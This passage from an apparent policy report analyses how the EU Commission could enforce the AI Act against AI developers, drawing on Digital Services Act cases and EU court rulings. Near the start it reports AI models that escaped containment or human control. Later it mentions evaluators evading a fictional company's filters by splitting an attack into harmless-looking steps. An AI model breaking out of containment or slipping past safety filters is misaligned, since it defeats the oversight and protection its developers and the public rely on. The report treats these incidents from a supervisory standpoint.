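No qualified alert had become public by the start of December 2026. The European Commission mentioned none in its accounts of the panel's work, including *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, and *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), which reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh told the Board about the panel on 18 November.

An alert could be confidential. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests, but it doesn't list alerts among the things to publish. Panel members must also keep confidential what they learn through the panel.

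The panel has already influenced supervision without issuing an alert. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Virkkunen. They discussed models that had escaped human control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and the use of AI to build more capable AI. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether the incident had affected the EU. It also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

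The question about changes is directly relevant to frameworks because a serious incident can require a signatory to reassess its own. If a company said it had changed nothing, the Office could ask why it still considered its framework adequate. An alert would have added little in these cases because the Office was already using Article 91.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. Members discussed the scope of their first work on model evaluations and on each of the four risks for which signatories must set tiers. The Commission also invited them to propose topics of their own, and how to measure loss of control would be a good one.

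## How the Commission has judged platforms' risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The Commission has fined two online marketplaces, Temu and AliExpress, over poor risk assessments under the Digital Services Act (DSA). This EU law requires the largest online platforms to assess and mitigate systemic risks, much as AI developers must. The DSA sets no numerical standard for a good assessment, so the Commission had to explain what was wrong with each one. Its reasons are a guide to how it might judge an AI company's framework.

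### Four duties and their counterparts in the Code

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Four of those duties resemble parts of the Code.

| DSA duty | What the platform must do | Closest counterpart in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | Assess systemic risks every year, and before it launches a function likely to have a critical impact on them | The full risk assessment before release, and the yearly check of the framework |
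| Mitigation (Article 35) | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks | Safeguards for each risk tier |
| Audit (Article 37) | Pay for an independent audit every year | None for the framework, although outsiders test some models |
| Publication (Article 42) | Publish the assessment, the measures and the audit report, without confidential details | Summaries, and only in some cases |

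A DSA risk assessment is more like a Model Report than a framework, because it describes the risks of an existing service. The Commission's criticisms of platforms therefore apply most directly to Model Reports. The criticisms also matter for frameworks, because a company with no method for measuring a risk will struggle to report on it.

### Six cases and how long they took

A DSA case usually begins with a request for information. The Commission may then open formal proceedings and send the company preliminary findings. The company can examine the Commission's file and reply. If the Commission still believes the company broke the law, it adopts a non-compliance decision, usually with a fine. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission may accept and make binding.

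| Case | Starting point | Preliminary finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite's reward programme | Request on 17 April 2024 | None | Binding commitments on 5 August 2024, after less than 4 months |
| AliExpress, illegal products | Request on 6 November 2023 | 18 June 2025, after 19 months | Fine of €550 million on 20 July 2026, after 32 months |
| Temu, illegal products | Request on 28 June 2024 | 28 July 2025, after 13 months | Fine of €200 million on 28 May 2026, after 23 months |
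| TikTok, addictive design | Proceedings opened in February 2024 | February 2026, after about 24 months | TikTok rejected the finding |
| Meta, children under 13 | Proceedings opened on 16 May 2024 | 29 April 2026, after 23 months | Meta disagreed with the finding |
| Meta, scam advertisements | Proceedings opened in April 2024 | 3 December 2026, after about 31 months | Meta rejected the finding |

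The last three cases took longer than the table suggests, because the Commission normally requests information before it opens proceedings.

*EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission had issued three fines under the DSA by 20 July 2026. The third, a €120 million fine for X in December 2025, concerned transparency, not risk assessment. So did the preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok described in The Independent's *EU accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching transparency rules* (October 2025).

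These cases are slow compared with the development of AI models. The Commission sent its first binding requests to AI developers in August 2026. At the pace of the Temu case, a preliminary finding would follow in September 2027 and a fine in July 2028. At the pace of the AliExpress case, the dates would be March 2028 and April 2029. By then a developer would probably have replaced the model several times. Temu complained that its own fine concerned its first DSA assessment and did not reflect its current systems.

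### Is the assessment about this company's product?

Kroet reported in July 2025 that, in the Commission's preliminary view, Temu's October 2024 risk assessment relied on general industry information rather than details of Temu's own marketplace. The Commission kept this criticism in its final decision. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu also failed to properly assess how its recommendation system and influencer promotions could spread illegal products.

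Article 34 of the DSA supports this criticism, because it requires platforms' assessments to be "specific to their services". The Code doesn't use the same phrase for frameworks, but its requirement is similar, because an adequate framework has to suit the risks of the signatory's own models.

Suppose Company A earns most of its money from AI agents that manage other companies' computer networks, but its framework discusses only people who ask a chatbot for hacking advice. The AI Office could object that the framework describes a typical AI company rather than Company A. It could make the same objection to a Model Report that cites published research on how little "current language models" help hackers but includes no tests of the model the company is about to release.

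When a framework uses the same method as other companies' frameworks, the AI Office should look for an explanation of why that method fits this company's models. The yardstick shouldn't lead the Office to reject a method just because it is shared. RAND's security levels, for example, may suit more than one developer.

### Does the evidence support it?

Temu's assessment also underestimated how often customers came across illegal products. To show this, the Commission had an independent organisation buy and test goods from Temu. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained too much of certain chemicals or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities also showed high rates of illegal goods in the categories tested.

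*EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that complaints the consumer organisation BEUC filed in May 2024 helped to start the investigation into Temu. BEUC later published tests in which toys contained up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm.

The Commission used statistics and research to challenge Meta's risk assessment in the case about children under 13. Its preliminary view was that the assessment was incomplete and arbitrary, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană constată, Meta ignoră și merge mai departe* (2026), a Romanian report that reproduces the Commission's announcement. The assessment conflicted with evidence that about 10 to 12 percent of children under 13 use Instagram or Facebook, and Meta had apparently ignored readily available research showing that younger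 children are more vulnerable. The Commission therefore wanted Meta to change how it assesses risk as well as its age checks.

TikTok had relevant data but apparently didn't use it in its risk assessment. According to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană*, another Romanian account, the Commission found that the assessment ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it kept records of customers using its model for cyberattacks but based its risk estimate only on benchmark scores.

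A company's metric can also measure the wrong thing. According to CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, AliExpress relied on a single quantitative indicator that did not adequately measure whether its moderation stopped illegal products from appearing or reappearing. xAI's limit on answers to forbidden questions has the same weakness. The Commission's reasoning suggests that it would not accept such a figure merely because anyone can check it.

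In the Temu case, the Commission compared the company's description of the risk with the facts and found that they didn't match, so it didn't have to specify how many dangerous toys would be acceptable. The AI Office could do the same if a developer reports that its model gives hackers little help and the Office's tests show otherwise. The method works less well on Company A's promise to act when its model gives "significant help", because no test result clearly contradicts it. But the Commission did not accept vagueness as a defence from Temu. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that Temu's assessment "lacks specificity" and "is not grounded in solid evidence".

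The AI Office could probably run its own version of the shopping test by opening an ordinary customer account and trying to get round a model's filters. A company's terms of use might forbid this, in which case using Article 92 would be safer.

### Did the company finish it before launch?

TikTok Lite, a version of the app, had a programme that gave users points they could exchange for things like Amazon vouchers. The Commission worried that the programme would encourage addictive behaviour, especially in minors. On 17 April 2024 it asked TikTok for the risk assessment within 24 hours and for details of its safeguards by 26 April, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*. TikTok missed the 24-hour deadline, and the Commission opened proceedings on 22 April.

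TikTok launched the TikTok Lite rewards programme without first doing the risk assessment that the DSA required. It suspended the programme soon after the Commission opened proceedings, and later promised to withdraw it permanently from the EU and not to launch another programme that would get round the withdrawal. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* reports that the Commission made these commitments binding on 5 August and closed the case.

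For the AI Office, the most useful part of the case is the 24-hour deadline. A company that assessed a risk before launch can quickly send the existing document, while one that didn't would have to write it overnight. Article 91 of the AI Act sets no minimum time for a reply, so the Commission could give a developer one or two days to send its test plan, its thresholds and the dates it set them. It should allow more time for questions that require new analysis.

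For example, on the day Company A releases a model, the AI Office could ask it for the document that defined "significant help" for that release. If the company takes three weeks to provide the document, the Office has reason to doubt that it existed before the tests.

The case was quick partly because TikTok's assessment was missing, which is much easier to prove than that an assessment is inadequate. The programme was also new and easy to withdraw, whereas an AI developer would be far less willing to give up its main model.

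### Do the safeguards work?

The Commission found that AliExpress's safeguards often didn't work. Its detection system missed many illegal products and left others online for weeks after finding them. Some shops stayed open after AliExpress had sanctioned them for selling illegal goods. Sellers could also avoid strict checks by putting a product in the wrong category. Evaluators got round Company A's filters in a similar way, by splitting an attack into harmless-looking steps.

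The Commission also found that AliExpress had underestimated its moderators' workload and overestimated its detection system, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). An AI developer that promises human review of suspicious accounts should likewise be able to show how many of those accounts its staff review and how many they don't.

On 17 November 2026, the Commission issued a second preliminary finding against Temu, this time about its safeguards. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes several problems that an AI company could also have:

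- Temu required test reports for only a small share of products and often didn't check the reports it received.
- The number of human moderators did not grow with the number of listings.
- Temu closed individual stores, but a trader with several stores could continue selling through the others.

An AI developer has the last of these problems if it bans a user for asking for help with a cyberattack but the user can open a new account the same day. A framework that lists "account bans" as a safeguard for its cyber tier should therefore explain how the developer stops banned users from coming back.

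In the scam advertisement case, Meta defended its safeguards by saying it had removed 159 million advertisements and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*. This kind of defence is common, but the figures measure how much Meta removed, not how much risk remained. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reports that the Commission pointed to evidence that the risk had stayed largely the same across Meta's first four yearly reports. Likewise, a developer's claim to have blocked ten million dangerous requests means little unless the developer also estimates how many got through.

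The Commission has suggested specific changes even in preliminary findings. It said TikTok's tools for limiting screen time were easy to dismiss and that the company might have to disable infinite scrolling over time, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

The Commission also expects platforms to follow their own rules. Meta's terms exclude children under 13, but a child could give a false date of birth with no effective check. Virkkunen says that terms and conditions "should not be mere written statements" (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Intensifies Child Safety Enforcement, Flags Gaps in Meta Age Checks*). The Code similarly requires signatories to implement what their frameworks describe.

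In that case, the Commission also used its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors as a benchmark for Meta, according to Shrivastava's *EU says Meta's safeguards fail to stop under-13 users on FB, Instagram*. Guidance on measurable risk tiers would give the AI Office a similar benchmark.

### Correcting a bad assessment

Under the DSA, a company that loses such a case must submit an action plan. The European Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators, has a month to give its opinion, and the Commission has another month to decide. Temu had until 28 August 2026 to propose how it would correct its risk assessment, and the Commission accepted its plan on 26 October. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu promised an analysis tailored to its platform and "reliable metrics" to judge whether its measures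 reduce the risk. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment. Fakti.bg's *EC*, a Bulgarian news report, adds that an independent auditor must check how Temu carries out the plan.

Under the DSA, the Commission could reject an action plan that replaced Temu's general statements with new general statements. The AI Act has no similar procedure for a bad framework.

The AliExpress case shows the limits of negotiated commitments. In June 2025 the company made binding commitments on matters such as complaints, trader identification and advertising transparency. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* describes an independent trustee who would report to the Commission each year on how AliExpress carried them out. The commitments didn't settle the main dispute over risk assessment and mitigation, and the Commission fined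 the company a year later. According to Jahangir, the Commission also found that the commitments lacked specific, measurable targets and external verification.

If an AI developer offers commitments under Article 93(3), the AI Office should therefore check which faults the commitments leave out as well as what the developer promises. The DSA also gives the Commission a stronger remedy if a company breaks its promises, because a breach of binding commitments is itself a breach of the DSA and can lead to a fine. It is doubtful whether a breach of commitments would itself breach the AI Act and allow a fine.

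An authority can also accept too little after a fine. X submitted an action plan after it was fined, and the Board thought some of the plan's measures were insufficient. The Commission asked for clarifications and then accepted the plan.

### Where the comparison fails

The Commission has a much firmer legal basis for criticising a platform's risk assessment than for criticising an AI company's framework.

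| Subject | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess risk | Detailed rules in the law, including when to assess and what to consider | A short duty in Article 55, with the framework left to a voluntary code |
| Independent audit | Required every year, and also covers commitments under DSA codes of conduct | Not required |
| Order to correct a bad assessment | Yes, through an action plan | No clear power |
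| Maximum fine for an infringement | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Maximum fine for a misleading answer | 1% of worldwide turnover | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Penalty for each day of delay | Yes | Apparently not |

The Commission found that Temu had infringed the Digital Services Act by assessing its risks badly, whereas a developer whose framework falls short of the Code does not infringe the AI Act for that reason alone. The AI Act is stricter in one respect, because a developer risks a larger percentage of its turnover than a platform does for lying about its tests.

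The risks from AI models are also harder to measure. The Commission could buy a dangerous toy and count how many chargers failed, but no model has yet helped someone cause a blackout across Europe. An AI developer has to assess such risks from tests, models of attacks and expert judgment, which leave more room for honest disagreement.

The DSA cases weaken the argument that the AI Office can't reject a framework without a numerical standard. The DSA uses words such as "diligently" and "effective", which are no more precise than "appropriate" in the Code, yet the Commission has issued large fines under it. In the AliExpress case, the Commission took the law's novelty into account in the company's favour only when calculating the fine. The fine was still a record, and AliExpress called it disproportionate. Lewis Silkin says the company reportedly plans to challenge it in court. The Commission's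 interpretation remains open to challenge until the courts rule on such decisions.

### Yearly reports can become routine

The DSA's requirements for yearly reports and audits have not guaranteed good reports. Virkkunen said in the Temu case that risk assessments "are not box‐ticking exercises", which suggests that the Commission thinks some companies treat them that way. Meta had filed four yearly reports, but the risk of scam advertisements had changed little. According to Jahangir, the Board's second annual report, from July 2026, found that outsiders consistently identified risks that platforms' own assessments missed.

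It is also unclear how much the audits contributed to these cases. When the Commission listed its main evidence against Temu, it mentioned the company's reports and replies to requests, information from third parties, the test purchases and data from other authorities. It did not mention an audit, although the list was not complete. The Commission's evidence against AliExpress was similar.

Audits can still be useful because an auditor can see internal records that a consumer group can't. An auditor could tell the AI Office, for example, whether Company A had a manual that defined "significant help". But an auditor who only checks that each section of a framework exists would approve Company A's framework too. If the EU adds an audit duty to the AI Act, it should require auditors to test whether thresholds and safeguards work.

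Publication may matter more. Platforms must publish their reports, so BEUC or a university can run its own tests and compare the results with a platform's claims. The summaries that the Code requires give outsiders much less to compare.

### ChatGPT under both laws

The DSA and the AI Act could apply to the same company. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 120.4 million monthly EU users in the six months to 30 September 2025, well above the DSA's threshold of 45 million. The Commission was then considering whether to designate it as a very large online search engine, and it is unclear whether the Commission has since done so.

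Designating ChatGPT search under the DSA would give the Commission the DSA's powers over it, including yearly audits and fines of up to 6 percent of OpenAI's worldwide annual turnover. OpenAI would have to assess how the service spreads illegal content or affects elections, health and minors, and publish the results. The AI Act would still apply to the underlying model.

OpenAI might then cite recital 118 of the AI Act. If an AI model is built into a designated platform or search engine, the recital presumes that the model meets the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA doesn't cover. The presumption could help OpenAI show that it has met its duties on harmful manipulation, because the DSA already covers effects on elections and public debate. It would hardly help with duties on biological weapons or loss of control, which are not among the DSA's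 listed risks.

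## Companies' procedural rights and review by the EU courts

A developer that disagrees with the Commission can respond during the investigation and then challenge the decision in court. The General Court hears such cases first, and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law. Neither court appears to have ruled yet on enforcement against an AI developer. Their older judgments, mostly on customs and competition, are a fair guide to which arguments would help the fictional Company A.

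### A hearing before most measures

Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, is a single sentence. It gives providers of general-purpose models the rights that companies have when national authorities check the safety of their products. Those rights are in Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019):

- The authority must state the exact grounds for any measure, decision or order.
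- It must inform the company without delay, and explain how and by when the company can challenge the measure.
- It must first give the company at least 10 working days to comment. In urgent cases it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

If the Commission wants Company A to change its filters, it must therefore explain why and normally wait two weeks. Because it must give exact grounds, it also can't just call a framework "insufficiently robust", which would be as vague as Company A's "significant help".

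It is unclear whether a request for information counts as a "measure". If it does, the Commission would have to give two weeks' warning before each one, and a company could use that time to tidy its records. The Commission could reply that a request is not a measure, because it only gathers facts and Article 91 has its own rules on what a request must contain, and this seems the better reading.

### Twenty-one days and fifty pages

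Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. The Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 gives the company at least 21 days from receiving the findings to reply.

The reply can be up to 50 pages, with at most 4,700 characters per page. That allows nearly 40,000 words, which should be enough to defend one risk tier. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, which companies can request in competition cases.

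The time limit could be more of a problem. The evaluators needed four weeks to run their hacking tests on Company A's model, so the company couldn't repeat them in 21 days. It can ask for an extension, but must do so before the deadline and give reasons. The Commission doesn't have to consider late submissions.

### Who can read the file

Company A can ask to see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Only a small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the rest of the file without redactions. Company A chooses these people and gives their names to the Commission, and they can't tell the company what they read.

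This arrangement matters most if the Commission argues that a framework is not state-of-the-art. For example, the Commission might base that finding on a better hacking threshold in a competitor's unpublished framework. Company A's outside experts could read the threshold and explain why it wouldn't suit Company A's models, but the engineers who know those models best couldn't read it. The experts have one week to ask for a version the company may see, and the Commission grants such requests only if the company can't properly defend itself otherwise.

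The competitor can mark its business secrets, and the Commission must tell it before disclosing anything it has marked. If the competitor objects within a week, the Commission can still order disclosure in a reasoned decision, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing the material. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts. A company that doesn't identify its secrets when asked may lose protection for them.

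The right of access doesn't cover internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel. Company A might therefore never see an alert about its model, or the panel's advice on what to do. The Commission would still have to show Company A the evidence it used to prove the infringement.

### How long the Commission has

The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or of the day the conduct ended if it was continuous. Each request for information or model access, invitation to a structured dialogue, or opening of proceedings restarts the five years.

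Suppose Company C replaces an inadequate risk assessment on 1 June 2027. The Commission has until 1 June 2032 to fine it for the old one. If the Commission sends a request on 1 May 2030, the deadline moves to 1 May 2035. More requests can extend the deadline again, but not beyond 1 June 2037, ten years after the infringement ended.

The time limit for imposing a fine also stops running while a court case about the decision is pending. A company that gets a fine annulled because of a procedural mistake may therefore face a corrected decision several years later. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period.

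### Which acts a company can challenge

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company can ask the General Court to annul an act addressed to it. It has two months from notification to do so, plus ten days under the Court's rules. If Company A is notified of a fine on 3 April 2028, it must bring its case by 13 June. The Court can annul the fine only if the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed the law or misused its powers.

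The act must also have binding legal effects that change the company's position. In 1981, the Court of Justice refused to hear IBM's challenge to the charges the Commission had sent it in a competition case, because the charges were only a step towards a final decision. IBM could raise any faults in them once the Commission had made that decision.

| Act | Can the company challenge it? | Reason |
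|---|---|---|
| Fine | Yes | It is a binding decision |
| Decision requiring access to a model | Yes | It is a binding decision |
| Request for information (Article 91) or for a measure (Article 93) | Probably | The company risks a fine if it ignores the request |
| Opening of proceedings or preliminary findings | Almost certainly not | They prepare a later decision |
| Letter stating that a signatory no longer adheres to the Code | Unclear | It isn't an order, but the company may have to prove compliance in another way |
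| Remark in a meeting that a tier is vague | Probably not | It changes nothing in law |

The situation in the last row is awkward for companies because an informal remark may persuade Company A to rewrite its framework, and no judge would ever consider whether the AI Office was right. To get a judgment, Company A has to refuse to make the change and wait for the Commission to act. This gives the Office considerable influence as long as companies prefer to avoid a dispute, and it means that informal talks create no case law.

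The EU courts can normally only uphold or annul a decision. For fines, Article 101 of the AI Act gives them "unlimited jurisdiction", so they can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

### While the case is pending

A court challenge doesn't suspend the Commission's decision, so Company A would have to comply in the meantime unless a judge ordered a suspension. To get one, Company A would have to show that its case is plausible, that it risks serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's.

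Fines rarely meet these conditions, because a court can order the Commission to pay the money back. A company can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying at once. An order to hand over a model's weights could meet the conditions, since a leak would be permanent, but Company A would have to show that the Commission's security was too weak to protect the weights.

A court may refuse to suspend an obligation even if it would cause a company irreparable harm. In September 2023, the President of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act (DSA) to publish a database of its advertisements, after Amazon argued that publication would reveal confidential information. The Vice-President of the Court of Justice reversed this in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but found that a suspension could delay the DSA's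 aims for years. A judge might also refuse to suspend safety measures for an AI model, and would have a stronger reason to refuse if the model had already helped attackers.

### Objecting to questions

A developer can object that a request for information isn't necessary or doesn't explain its purpose. In 2016, the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's requests to HeidelbergCement and other cement makers in a competition case. The Commission had sent an extremely long list of questions more than two years after its first inspections, but gave only vague reasons for them. An AI Office request for "all documents on safety testing" would have the same weakness, which the Office could avoid by asking for one test plan and explaining what the framework leaves unclear.

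Company A could also claim a right not to incriminate itself, which is narrow for companies. In *Orkem*, a competition case from 1989, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand facts and existing documents even if they help to prove an infringement, but can't make a company admit the infringement. The EU courts would probably apply the same rule under the AI Act, because it also provides for large fines.

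| Question to Company A | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Send the minutes of the meeting at which you chose the 60 percent threshold | The company must send them |
| On what date did you choose the threshold? | The company must answer, since this is a fact |
| If you chose no threshold before the test, say so | Probably allowed, although the company would call it a forced admission |
| Explain why you failed to assess the risk properly | The company can refuse |

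The third question comes closest to being impermissible. The Commission could defend it by arguing that a missing threshold is a fact, and that the Commission would still have to prove that Company A had not assessed the risk in some other way. A safer version is "Send the document in which you chose the threshold, or confirm that there is none."

A company that believes a request is unlawful still takes a risk by not answering. Unless a judge suspends the request, the deadline continues to run, and the Commission can fine a company that later loses its challenge.

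### How closely judges examine technical findings

EU judges interpret the law for themselves, but they leave the Commission some discretion over complex technical and economic assessments. They don't repeat these assessments, and intervene only if the Commission made a manifest error. Two judgments show that the judges still check a good deal under this standard.

*Technische Universität München* (1991) concerned an electron microscope the university had imported from Japan. The Commission refused to exempt it from customs duty because its experts believed a European microscope was just as good. The Court of Justice held that the more discretion an authority has, the more important its procedural duties become. The Commission must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, let the person concerned comment, and give adequate reasons. It had failed on all three points. Nothing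 showed that its experts knew enough about the chemistry, biology and geography for which the university needed the microscope.

In *Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of a Commission decision to block a merger between a maker of drinks cartons and a maker of machines for plastic bottles. The Commission had predicted that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for those machines. The Court held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. It required particularly convincing evidence because the prediction depended on a long chain of events. Predictions about what an AI model might help criminals do often depend on such a chain too.

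### Applying the test to two findings

*Company A's cyber tier is not measurable.* The meaning of "measurable" is a question of interpretation, so the judges would decide it themselves and leave the Commission little discretion. They might hold that two competent teams should agree on whether a model has reached the tier, or they might choose a looser reading.

The Commission would have more discretion in applying the word to Company A's clause, but would still need evidence. It could give the same test results to two groups of experts and ask each whether they amounted to "significant help". If the groups disagreed, that would be good evidence that the clause doesn't work. But the Commission could still lose the case if it had ignored an internal manual in which Company A defined the term, because its evidence would be incomplete. The choice of experts also matters. Specialists in biological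 weapons would lack the expertise to judge a hacking threshold, just as the customs experts lacked the expertise to judge the microscope.

Winning on the clause wouldn't be enough to uphold a fine, because the Commission would still have to prove an infringement of Article 55.

*Company A's framework is not state-of-the-art.* This finding involves more technical judgment, so the judges would be more reluctant to disagree with it. If the Commission identified three published methods for setting a hacking threshold and explained why they were better than expert opinion alone, the judges would be unlikely to rank the methods for themselves.

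The courts would check the dates, however, because a method published in November 2027 can't show that a framework was out of date in August. They would also check whether the method suits Company A's models and whether the Commission answered the company's reasons for rejecting it. A low score in the grading by Stelling and colleagues would be poor evidence on its own, because the graders read only published texts.

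The Commission could therefore lose on its measurability finding because the judges interpret the term differently. If it lost on its finding about the state of the art, the more likely reason would be something missing from its case file.

### The General Court's 2025 rulings on the DSA

The General Court decided four DSA cases in autumn 2025. None concerned a fine or a company's risk assessment.

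| Company | Subject | Result | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zalando | Designation as a very large platform | Commission won, 3 September | By Zalando |
| Meta | Supervisory fee for 2023 | Meta won, 10 September | By the Commission |
| TikTok | Supervisory fee for 2023 | TikTok won, 10 September | By the Commission |
| Amazon | Designation as a very large platform | Commission won, 19 November | By Amazon |

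The cases on fees under the Digital Services Act (DSA) are the most useful warning for the AI Office. Platforms pay the Commission an annual fee that depends on their number of users. The Commission calculated those numbers with a common method, which it attached to each company's fee decision. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that a common method was sensible, because it treated companies equally and the companies' own figures were hard to compare. But the DSA required the Commission to set out its detailed method in a delegated act, to which the European Parliament and the Council could object. The court annulled TikTok's fee decision because the Commission had avoided that scrutiny.

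Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees*, called these procedural wins because the judges left open whether the third-party data behind the user numbers was fair. The companies did not get their money back immediately, because the judges provisionally kept the effects of the decisions so that the Commission could adopt its method properly (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). The Commission has up to 12 months from the day the judgments become final to do this. It appealed against both judgments on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment* on TikTok and its matching entry on Meta.

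Company A could rely on the TikTok ruling if the AI Office decided that every cyber tier needs a percentage and the Commission applied this in one fine after another. It could object that this is a general rule, and that Article 56 lets the Commission impose common rules by implementing act only if the Code is inadequate. The Commission would reply that the AI Act, unlike the DSA's article on fees, doesn't require it to set out its method for judging frameworks in any particular act. That reply is sound as long as the Commission gives reasons specific to Company A's models. The ruling is a bigger problem for the interim measures in the implementing regulation, whose legal basis was already doubtful, because it shows that judges examine closely whether the Commission chose the right type of act.

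The Zalando case helps the Commission against companies that lack data. Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the other sellers' goods count under the DSA. Zalando claimed about 30 million relevant users. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), the company couldn't separate these users from the rest, so the Commission was entitled to count all 83 million. By analogy, a developer that can't tell how much its model helps hackers might have to accept a cautious assumption. The analogy is weaker in a case about a fine, where the Commission has to prove the infringement. Zalando is also appealing against this reasoning, and MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists a reversed burden of proof and a breach of its rights of defence among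 the grounds.

Amazon argued that the DSA's strictest duties violated its fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025) reports that the judges agreed the duties interfered with that freedom but found the interference justified. They held that lawmakers had broad discretion and made no manifest error in deciding that very large marketplaces could pose systemic risks. A developer that challenged Article 55 itself would probably fail for the same reasons. The ruling gives less protection to the Commission's individual decisions, because the Commission doesn't have a legislature's discretion. Amazon has appealed, as Tar (2026) reported in February in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*.

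The EU courts have yet to decide their first case about a DSA fine. In February 2026, X and related parties brought three actions against the €120 million fine for breaching transparency rules. X complains of a superficial investigation and "systematic breaches of rights of defence", according to The Christian Post's *X challenges $140M fine under Europe's free speech censorship law*. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X. An American developer fined under the AI Act might get similar support, though this wouldn't change the legal test.

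These cases are slow. Zalando waited more than two years for a judgment on its April 2023 designation, and TikTok waited more than 21 months. An AI developer challenging a fine would face that wait after already going through the Commission's investigation.

### Can a company be fined under such an uncertain standard?

Company A's best defence is that it couldn't have known what the law required. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits punishment for conduct that was not an offence when it took place. The EU courts also apply this principle to large administrative fines, so a company must be able to foresee what could lead to one.

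Company A could point to gaps in the Code, such as the undefined word "measurable" and the missing performance indicators, and to competitors that use similar wording. If the Commission fines Company A in the same decision in which it first explains how precise a threshold has to be, it is arguably punishing the company under a rule written after the conduct.

The Commission can point out that EU law allows general terms whose meaning becomes clearer from case to case, and that it expects professionals to take legal advice. In 2015, the Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels but did not sell the cartels' products. Although no judgment had held a consultancy liable for this at the time of the meetings, the Court found that AC-Treuhand could have foreseen, with advice, that its conduct was illegal. AI developers have large legal teams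 and helped to write the Code, so they can hardly expect more protection than AC-Treuhand received.

The Commission has already faced a version of this argument under the DSA, when X claimed that the law needed more guidelines before it could be enforced. The Commission answered that the law was enforceable as it stood (Alaphilippe, 2026, *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*). The General Court also rejected Zalando's argument about legal certainty, but that case concerned the rules on which platforms count as very large, which set a threshold of 45 million users, so it is of little help in predicting how the court would treat a word like "appropriate".

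Similar wording in competitors' frameworks doesn't help Company A much. Under settled case law, a company can't escape a penalty just because others did the same and weren't penalized. At most, common practice suggests that the company was not negligent.

How well the defence works depends on what the Commission objects to. Company A has a weak case because it signed a code that requires measurable tiers, and "significant help" can't reasonably be called measurable without a test. Company C has a much stronger case because its tier for a blackout in three countries is precise, and neither the Act nor the Code specified how low the tier should be. A developer accused of falling behind the state of the art also has a good case if the Commission relies on an unpublished method that only one competitor uses.

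Guidance from the AI Office would weaken the defence for later frameworks, but the Commission couldn't safely use it to punish companies for earlier ones. The Commission can also account for an infringement's novelty by setting a lower fine. It fined AC-Treuhand only €1,000 the first time, in 2003, but a total of €348,000 in 2009 for two further cartels.

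## Informal exchanges with developers, August 2025 to June 2026

From August 2025 to August 2026, AI developers had duties under the AI Act, but the Commission couldn't fine them or force them to hand over documents and models. Supervision consisted of a promise of leniency to signatories, taskforce meetings and private talks with individual companies. The best-documented talks were about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. Much less is public about what the AI Office thought of the frameworks it received.

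### Leniency in the first year

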